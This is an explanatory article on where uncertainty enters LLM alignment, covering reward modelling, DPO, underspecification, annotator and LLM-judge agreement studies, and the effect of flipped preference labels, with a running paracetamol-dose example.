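# Sources of uncertainty in aligning large language models

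## How a language model is aligned and where uncertainty enters

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developers, users or society intend, and "alignment" also refers to how well that training succeeds. Because developers cannot write the intended behaviour into the network as rules, they adjust its numerical weights until its responses to a sample of requests look right. They then release the model and find out how it responds to other requests. Uncertainty in alignment comes from whatever keeps developers from predicting those responses, and from any doubt about which responses are right.

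Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. The model could state the limit and warn about liver damage (answer A), or give no figure and refer the user to a pharmacist (answer B). A nurse would want A, and someone who worries about overdoses may want B. Each stage of training changes how likely the model is to give each answer, and each stage could have turned out differently.

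### From raw text to preference pairs

In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a very large body of general text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The text that mentions paracetamol includes package leaflets, forum posts and detective novels, and a pretrained model may continue the question in the style of any of these. The weights start at random values and the text arrives in random order. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices. A training run is the complete training of one model, and two runs of the same recipe use the same data and settings but differ in their chance events.

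Post-training covers all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour as an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good answers to sample prompts and the developer trains the pretrained network to reproduce them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts. If the paracetamol question happened to go to a cautious contractor, the demonstration would look like B. The demonstrations also depended on the researchers, who wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The stated priorities changed during the project, from putting helpfulness to the user first in the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness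 first in the final evaluation.

Comparing answers is often easier than writing them, so the next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces several responses to one prompt, and an annotator judges which are better. Two responses labeled this way form a preference pair. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

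Label noise occurs when an annotator chooses a label they would not choose on careful reflection, for example because they were tired or misread the prompt. Annotators can also have diverging preferences, where they disagree even though each reports their own preference correctly, as the nurse and the worrier would over A and B. A developer with one label per pair cannot distinguish diverging preferences from label noise. Some developers replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's responses, and the judge's errors then enter at the same point.

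### From pairs to a score, and from the score to behaviour

A reward model learns from the pairs to give each response a single score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form (with the two responses here named A and B):

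P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the one they rejected.

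A score gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% preference for A. The gap is the same whether every annotator picks A six times in ten, or 60% of annotators always pick A and 40% always pick B. The developer cannot tell from the score which is the case, however many pairs they collect.

The model whose behaviour is in training is the policy, written π, and for each prompt it is a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

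E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The left-hand term is the average reward over training prompts x and responses y that the policy produces. The developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

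The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Dividing the reward by β magnifies differences in reward when β is below 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the reward model has learned the 0.41 gap from annotators who preferred A by 60 to 40. With β = 1, the best policy gives answer A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, so a modest majority among annotators becomes near-fixed behaviour. A modest error in the scores would grow in the same way. Real training stops short of the theoretically best policy, and where it stops depends partly on which responses the policy happened to sample.

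Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one takes the Bradley-Terry difference. Training then minimises the average of

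−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO removes a stage at which things could have come out differently, but it relies on the same pairs and the same assumption about how scores produce choices.

### After release

Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors could not see the context in which a prompt or an answer would appear, and over 96% of their data was in English. After release, a user may ask the paracetamol question in Tagalog or at the end of a long, despairing conversation, or hospital software may send the question and copy the answer into a chart. These are all distribution shifts, which are differences between the inputs or circumstances of training and those of use.

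How a model responds to new inputs depends partly on what the training data left open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on new inputs. Similarly, the equation a + b = 10 has many solutions, which give different values for a − b. For example, one training run might yield a model that withholds dose figures from users who mention distress, and another run a model that withholds them from users who write very short messages. If the distressed users in the data all wrote short messages, a test on similar data cannot distinguish the two models. The random seed determines which one the developer gets, and the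 difference appears when the model is used in a different setting.

The right answer can also change after a model is trained. Medical guidance changes, and so does public opinion about what a chatbot should tell a stranger, but the model's weights stay the same. Instructions to annotators cannot cover every case in advance, so they resemble what economists call an incomplete contract.

### Five sources

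Sorted by cause, the things that could have come out differently fall under five heads.

| Source | What varies | How it is observed | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in training | Starting weights, order of the data, responses that happen to come up during training | Train again with another seed and nothing else changed | Several runs and a choice among them; averaging over reward models; data that exclude the unwanted solutions |
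| Noise and conflict in the feedback | The label on a preference pair | Several annotators per pair; the same annotator twice | Checking and relabelling, for noise; for conflict, a decision about whose preference counts |
| Limits on what a score or network can represent | How much of people's preferences survives in one number or one set of weights | Proofs; error that remains however much data the developer adds | Several scores, or a distribution in place of one score; a different or larger network |
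| Settings that differ from training | Language, length of conversation, tools, kind of user | Tests in deliberately changed settings; monitoring after release | Training on more settings; restrictions on use |
| Social norms that change | Which answer people regard as right | Surveys repeated over time; records of rules and policies | Regular revision of the guidelines, then retraining |

The table has no row for the randomness with which a finished model picks its words. A user who asks the same question twice may get A and then B, but a developer can easily measure this randomness by repeating the question, and can reduce it by having the model always choose its most probable next token. The randomness still affects how to interpret a test score.

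### Scatter and systematic error

Let a behaviour score S be 1 if the model states the correct limit with a warning and 0 if it does not. The law of total variance splits the variation in S into a part within runs and a part between them:

Var(S) = E( Var(S | run) ) + Var( E(S | run) )

Suppose three hypothetical runs of one recipe give the correct answer 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. A score of 0 or 1 with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the variances within the runs are 0.09, 0.21 and 0.25, and their average is 0.183. The success rates vary around their mean of 70% with variance 0.027, which brings the total variance to 0.21.

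The between-run part is only about an eighth of the total variance, but it does not shrink when the developer collects more answers from the same run. Suppose the developer picks one run at random and averages 100 of its answers to estimate what the recipe produces. The variance of the estimate is 0.183/100 + 0.027, which gives a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The sampling of answers alone would give only 4. An error bar computed from the 100 answers describes only that model on that question, not what the next run would do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) criticizes machine-learning papers more broadly for routinely reporting confidence intervals but seldom confronting brittle modelling assumptions or distribution shift. It asks alignment researchers to state with each result the conditions under which it holds.

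Neither part of the variance measures an error that all runs share. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around spots they judged cancerous. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training images, so retraining with a new seed should reproduce the fault. They distinguish such structural failures, which identically trained models should share, from failures due to underspecification, where the models differ in ways that repeated training can expose.

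Whether an error counts as scatter also depends on which steps are repeated. A careless label is a random error when the annotator makes it, but it then stays the same in every training run on that data set. If the developer varies only the seed, the error is therefore systematic. The developer would have to collect the labels again to see it vary.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians also commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that no further knowledge removes. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which no model can predict however much data it has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks as knowledge grows. An example is a model giving a wrong figure for a new medicine that is absent from its training data.

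Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can depend on when it is assessed and what information is still obtainable. If a user asks "how much can I take?" without naming a medicine, no amount of training can identify the right dose, so the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric, yet one clarifying question removes it. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) objects to the dichotomy partly because it fits single predictions better than exchanges over several turns. The classification can also change during development. Before a training run, the effect of the random seed is like a coin toss, but afterwards the model is fixed and the developer can examine it, so the remaining uncertainty is epistemic.

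*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) argues that the terms themselves are at fault because they conflate the source of uncertainty (data or model) with whether it can be reduced. For example, variation between annotators comes from the data and is often treated as irreducible, but clearer guidelines can reduce it. The paper therefore puts source and reducibility on separate axes, and the table above does the same by giving each its own column.

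Other published taxonomies mostly divide up how a model generates an answer. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in decoding, the step that picks words from the model's probabilities. They vary one at a time, by paraphrasing the question, fine-tuning copies of the model with different seeds, or sampling repeatedly, and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They warn that the three measures do not add up to a total, because an ambiguous question also makes sampling more erratic. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) list the input, the parameters, the probabilities over next tokens, and decoding as the four sources. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) also lists four, including difficulty with rare words or complex syntax and errors made during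 generation. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the older terms, classifying input uncertainty as aleatoric, parameter uncertainty as epistemic, and variation between sampled outputs as a mixture of the two.

These schemes help people decide whether to trust a particular answer, but a developer predicting how a training recipe will turn out also needs to account for the earlier stages. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to meeting that need. It covers the stages from data collection to use, including alignment, where uncertainty enters through inconsistent annotation and differing interpretations of the guidelines.

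### When the target itself is in dispute

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes normative uncertainty as being unsure of the right thing to do, and treats it as the rational response to disagreement between people and between theories. This uncertainty extends beyond moral questions. For example, an answer about paracetamol also has to satisfy the law and good medical practice, and reasons from these domains interact.

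Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both assume there is a fact to be right or wrong about, such as which side a coin lands on or what dose limit a reference book gives. Suppose the developer collects labels until it is certain that 60% of people want answer A and 40% want answer B. It still has to decide whether the model should give A, B, or different answers to different people, and more labels of the same kind will not help it decide.

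This uncertainty could still be epistemic, on the view that there is a right answer nobody has found yet. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this kind of view epistemicism. Under it, if two communities apply a word such as "safe" differently to the same thing, either they are ignorant of its true boundary or they are describing distinct objects. An earlier paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that defining safety throughout development is a wider problem than ignorance about which ethical norms apply. The view also requires moral facts to exist. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), nobody can reliably know whether they do, so anyone who aligns a system has to make normative assumptions to resolve conflicts of value. Even if moral facts exist, preference labels record what annotators chose, and collecting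 more labels only improves the estimate of those choices.

Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, so that the nurse gets A and the worrier gets B. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and the answers might affect people who belong to none of them.

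## Studies of the people and models that give feedback

A preference label is one person's answer on one occasion. Another annotator might have answered differently, and so might the same person a few days later. Researchers can check both possibilities by showing the same two responses to several people or to one person twice. They can test LLM judges in the same way.

### Measuring agreement

Two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half the time, so a raw agreement rate overstates how much they have in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 preference pairs. They both choose response A in 40 pairs and both choose B in 30. In 20 pairs only Ana chooses A, and in 10 only Ben does. They agree on 70% of the pairs. Ana chose A 60% of the time and Ben 50%, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would still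 agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the pairs. Kappa compares their agreement beyond chance with the most they could have had:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below 0.

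Many annotation tasks use a scale, for example from "A much better" to "B much better", on which some disagreements are worse than others. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a gap of four steps counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that handles any number of raters and missing ratings. Researchers commonly take 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

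### Several people judging the same responses

The developers of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public preference data sets, originally released only one combined label for each pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained the individual labels and examined where annotators disagreed. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose the response they preferred or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

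A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Under a stricter definition, which requires significant preferences in both directions, HelpSteer2 had the larger share of diverging pairs, at 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref.

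Counting disagreements does not show what caused them. If four people shared the same preference but each picked the wrong response by mistake 10% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous on 34% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and drew up a list of ten possible causes. To test whether the list could be applied consistently, three of the researchers coded 50 more pairs from each data set, and reached a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Six of the causes are below, with the share of diverging pairs in which each appeared. One pair can have several causes.

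| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one response uses 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Asked to compare two styles of hot pot, one response uses a numbered list and the other uses headings | 20% | 32% |
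| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that assume different amounts of physics | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | A response about an algorithm contains a mistake | 14% | 24% |

The other four causes concern refusals. Annotators disagreed over refusals for safety reasons, over refusals in which the model said it was unable to do the task, over whether the model should comply or refuse, and over which of two refusals was better. The paracetamol question would belong in this group, since answer A gives the dose and answer B declines to.

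Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error, and that more than 75% involve things like length, complexity or an underspecified request. The low share for errors supports this, but it does not measure label noise directly, because the category covers mistakes in the response. Some annotators may have missed the mistake, which would be label noise, while others may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. The other categories may also include label noise, because a coder who reads two responses afterwards can nearly always find some difference in length or format, even if the annotator chose carelessly. The samples are also small, at 50 to 100 pairs, so a share of 24% has a margin of error of 8 to 12 percentage points.

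### Reward models trained on divided opinion

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models pick up these disagreements. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. They evaluated the models on 500 new pairs from each data set.

One model learned to predict the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 from majority labels. On pairs where no annotator had opposed the majority's choice, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The difference was 1.22 on diverging pairs, 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences in both directions, and only 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The model thus scored strongly divisive pairs more like clear wins than like ties, and a policy trained on its scores would get nearly as much reward for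 taking one side of a dispute as for getting an uncontroversial answer right.

If a reward model gave divisive pairs smaller score gaps, a developer could use the gap to detect them. The researchers tested this with the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen one people agreed on. The standard reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

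Training on all the labels did not help the model identify divisive pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split in the labels should push the two responses' scores together. But each pair has only a handful of labels, and the model has to predict from the text alone whether people would split over a new pair. On MultiPref, switching from majority labels to all labels lowered the average probability that the model gave to its preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 in agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 in ties. The model became less confident in general, but the AUROC for telling divisive pairs from agreed ones did not improve.

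Reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, instead of a single number, were somewhat better at detecting when people would disagree over two responses. The best reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, a model that predicted a mean and a variance reached 0.615 and picked the preferred response as accurately as a standard model. The text of the two responses therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree, but not enough for these methods to detect it reliably.

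### One person judging twice

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, asking them to judge it again can test whether they have settled preferences or were careless, which reading the pairs afterwards cannot do. Annotators with settled preferences should give the same answers again, while careless annotators often would not.

People may also have no settled preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this case about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drawing on older research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the respondent has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.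 Psychologists also describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone may choose A over B when asked to pick one, but rate B higher when asked to score each.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a training data set in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points and the largest was 90. They sorted the cases into four classes.

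| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (the annotator misread or misunderstood the task) | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's words received 47 and 1 |
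| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

The researchers classified the cases themselves. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They call their classification an interpretation and accept that others might classify borderline cases differently.

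Because the researchers selected cases for their inconsistency, the 57% is a share of 44 large discrepancies and doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. The classes are also defined partly by content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes because the researchers could think of no reason to prefer one such reply to another. These coding rules would by themselves produce much of the close match between content and class, which the researchers treat as evidence that the classes are meaningful. A single misclick would also look the same as a non-attitude.

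The same authors also examined PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. Annotators usually gave both versions similar ratings, but in 17% of cases the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators gave ratings that far apart.

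In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent annotators' errors do lean in one direction, averaging over more annotators would not cancel them. But some of the difference may come from the rating scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Developers could not easily screen for inconsistent annotators, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

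*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember personal information, tested more directly whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to their personal information and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer for 51 of them (68%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the original preference was strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was slight.

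Suppose each person has a fixed preference and departs from it with probability e each time, independently. Their two answers match if both follow the preference or both depart from it, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². This equals 0.68 when e is 0.2, so about one label in five would be noise. The calculation treats every mismatch as a reversal, although some participants may have moved to "about the same", and it assumes that nobody changed their mind for good reason. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 79%, or in a wider range if a few participants were unusually erratic. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. Because of this difference, the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their reward model.

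### Studies that find stable raters

Other researchers have found people to be much more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, in reversed order and with at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated ratings, 19 were identical for similarity of meaning, 18 for similarity of form and 16 for overall similarity. No rating changed by more than one point.

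Differences in method help explain the gap. Qiu and colleagues asked how alike two texts were, which leaves less room for mood or changing priorities than asking which one a person would rather receive. Their repeats came within the same round of rating, when people might still remember their answers, rather than three days later. They also reported all the repeats, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only those that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The scales matter too, because one step on a five-point scale is a quarter of its range. The eight overall ratings that changed by one point would each have counted as inconsistent under a 15-point threshold on a 100-point scale.

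How well people agree also depends on what they are rating. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses to questions in areas such as mathematics, factual knowledge and writing. The average correlation between two annotators was a very high 0.967. The responses came from a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and probably included many obvious failures. Responses from current models are seldom so easy to compare. Clear criteria and a second round of rating can also improve agreement. For SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier cite an agreement among experts of 0.413 in the first round and 0.713 in the second.

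Raters who are consistent with themselves can still disagree with one another. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity, even though each person mostly repeated their own ratings. In preference data, the same pattern would suggest differing preferences rather than label noise. To detect it, a developer needs several annotators per pair and some repeated ratings from each annotator. Even a small set of repeated items would give a rough estimate of how much disagreement is noise.

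### LLM judges

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same input because it normally samples its words at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models as judges, three times each with the same prompts and settings. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with an article. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. In another task, MT-Bench, the judge picked the better of two conversations, which is closer to labelling preference pairs. Agreement there was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may be more consistent.

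If the developer turns off sampling, the judge will give the same answer each time, but it will not necessarily be right more often, because this hides random error without removing it. On the summary task, Qwen3's accuracy, adjusted for the unequal numbers of consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% across runs with sampling. A majority vote over three sampled runs, which removes some of the random error, reached 80.6%. For Llama 3.1, the corresponding figures were 58.4%, 59.1% and 61.4%.

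Neither method removes an error that the judge makes every time. A judge that gave every response a score of 70 would be perfectly consistent but couldn't tell good responses from bad ones. Tiwari found a less extreme case in two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which scored the same 300 responses as the nine human annotators. LLaMA gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of responses and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average and Qwen's almost 10, so the more consistent judge was also the less accurate one. The two judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.531) more than either agreed with people, so a developer who checked one against the other would have been too optimistic. This is a small preprint with weak judges, and its correlations may not carry over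 to stronger models, but repetition cannot reveal a shared bias in stronger models either.

Some biases appear where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge pairs from MultiPref and found that it declared a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people were split over whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave responses that covered several readings an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user for clarification. If a developer used such a judge to label the paracetamol pair, it would probably choose answer A repeatedly, and the labels would look like a consensus even though people are divided.

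The study of chatbot memory also found a similar bias, with automatic evaluators favouring personalised answers substantially more often than the users did. An LLM judge with access to the users' personal information matched their strong preferences 59.6% of the time. Noise in the users' labels explains only part of the shortfall. By the calculation above, a repeat rate of 73.9% implies that about 15% of the strong preferences were noise, so a perfect predictor of what users really wanted would have matched about 85% of them.

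### From labels to behaviour

None of these studies trained a policy on the labels it examined and observed how the resulting model behaved. Zhang and colleagues stopped at reward models, as did *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent annotators would improve even a reward model.

The same rate of inconsistency could have very different effects. If annotators mislabel one comparison in five at random, the reward model will learn weaker preferences but should still rank the responses correctly, given enough data. If tired annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the same number of errors could train the model to be long-winded. Disagreement among annotators could matter little for formatting but a lot for refusals, where a policy that always sides with the majority would never give the minority the answer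 they wanted. Measuring these effects requires training models on labels that differ in a known way.

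## Wrong labels in theory and in controlled experiments

Researchers who reverse some labels in a preference data set know how many they changed, and can compare the resulting model with one trained on the original data. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, they can derive part of the result with simple algebra.

### The effect of random flips

Suppose people who answer carefully prefer response A to response B with probability p, and an accident then flips each label with probability e. A recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the annotator preferred B and a flip did occur. The observed preference for A is therefore

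p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the gap the reward model learns falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Response A still has the higher score. The order of the scores is preserved for every pair as long as e is below one half, because the observed rate is then above 50% whenever p is.

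If 20% of labels are flipped, the reward gap between A and B cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, because only 80% of the labels will favour A even if everyone prefers it. The effect on the policy depends on the penalty β. If 90% of people prefer A, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and β = 1, the flips reduce how often the best policy gives A from 90% to 74%. With β = 0.1, it almost always gives A, with or without flips.

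Flipped labels also make the direction of a weak preference harder to detect. If 55% of people prefer A, about 400 independent labels are enough to put the observed rate two standard errors above 50%. If each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, the observed rate is only 53%, and the same confidence requires about 1,100 labels. Flips shrink the distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the variance of a label stays close to 1/4. For a true rate near 50%, the number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 for e = 0.2 and 25 for e = 0.4.

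### Errors that depend on the example

Annotators' mistakes usually depend on what they are reading. Suppose careful readers prefer the shorter of two answers about paracetamol with probability 0.9, but tired annotators tend to pick the longer one, which flips 60% of the labels on such pairs. The observed preference for the short answer is then 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.42, and the short answer's score ends up 0.32 below the long answer's. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.42 more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.9.

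The average flip rate does not show this. If a quarter of the pairs have a flip rate of 60% and the rest have a rate of about 7%, the average is 20%, the same as in the harmless case above.

Uneven errors can reverse an order even when no flip rate reaches one half. Suppose people prefer a safe response to a harmful one with probability 0.9 and a tidy response to an untidy one with probability 0.7, and a response's score is the sum of a part for safety and a part for format. With clean labels, a safe but untidy response beats a harmful but tidy one by 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35. Now suppose harm is hard to spot and annotators get 40% of the safety labels wrong, but make no mistakes about format. The learned gap for safety is only 0.32, so the harmful response wins by 0.53. (This assumes that the reward model learned each gap from pairs that differ in only one respect.)

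### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) do in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let h be the difference inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, which is positive when the policy favours the recorded choice more strongly than the reference policy does.

Ordinary DPO minimises ℓ(h) = −log σ(h). For the opposite label the loss would be ℓ(−h). Robust DPO minimises

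[ (1 − e) ℓ(h) − e ℓ(−h) ] / (1 − 2e)

The term (1 − e) ℓ(h) trains the policy towards the recorded label, weighted by the chance that the label is right. The term e ℓ(−h) is the weighted loss for the opposite label, and subtracting it removes the average effect of the flips. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e. On average, the loss for the wrong label therefore has weight −e(1 − e) from the cases where the recorded label is correct and +e(1 − e) from the cases where it is wrong, and these cancel. The loss for the correct label has weight (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, so dividing by 1 − 2e makes the average loss the same as on clean labels.

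Robust DPO's correction makes training less stable. With e = 0.2, the weights on the two losses are 1.33 and −0.33, and with e = 0.4 they are 3 and −2. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each method updates the policy on a given pair. In ordinary DPO the strength is proportional to 1 − σ(h), so it shrinks as the policy fits the label. Robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e), so at e = 0.2 the strength never falls below 0.33. When a pair has only one label, no opposing label offsets this update, and the loss can keep falling as the policy makes the rejected response ever less likely.

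Robust DPO also needs the right value of e. In effect it solves the flip equation for p, which gives (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e). For an observed rate of 0.74, setting e to 0.2 recovers the correct 0.9, and setting it to 0.1 gives 0.8. Setting it to 0.3 gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability, and training would then widen the score gap without limit. Repeated labels can provide a rough estimate of e, but the 75 repeated comparisons in the chatbot memory study are compatible with any value between about 0.12 and 0.31.

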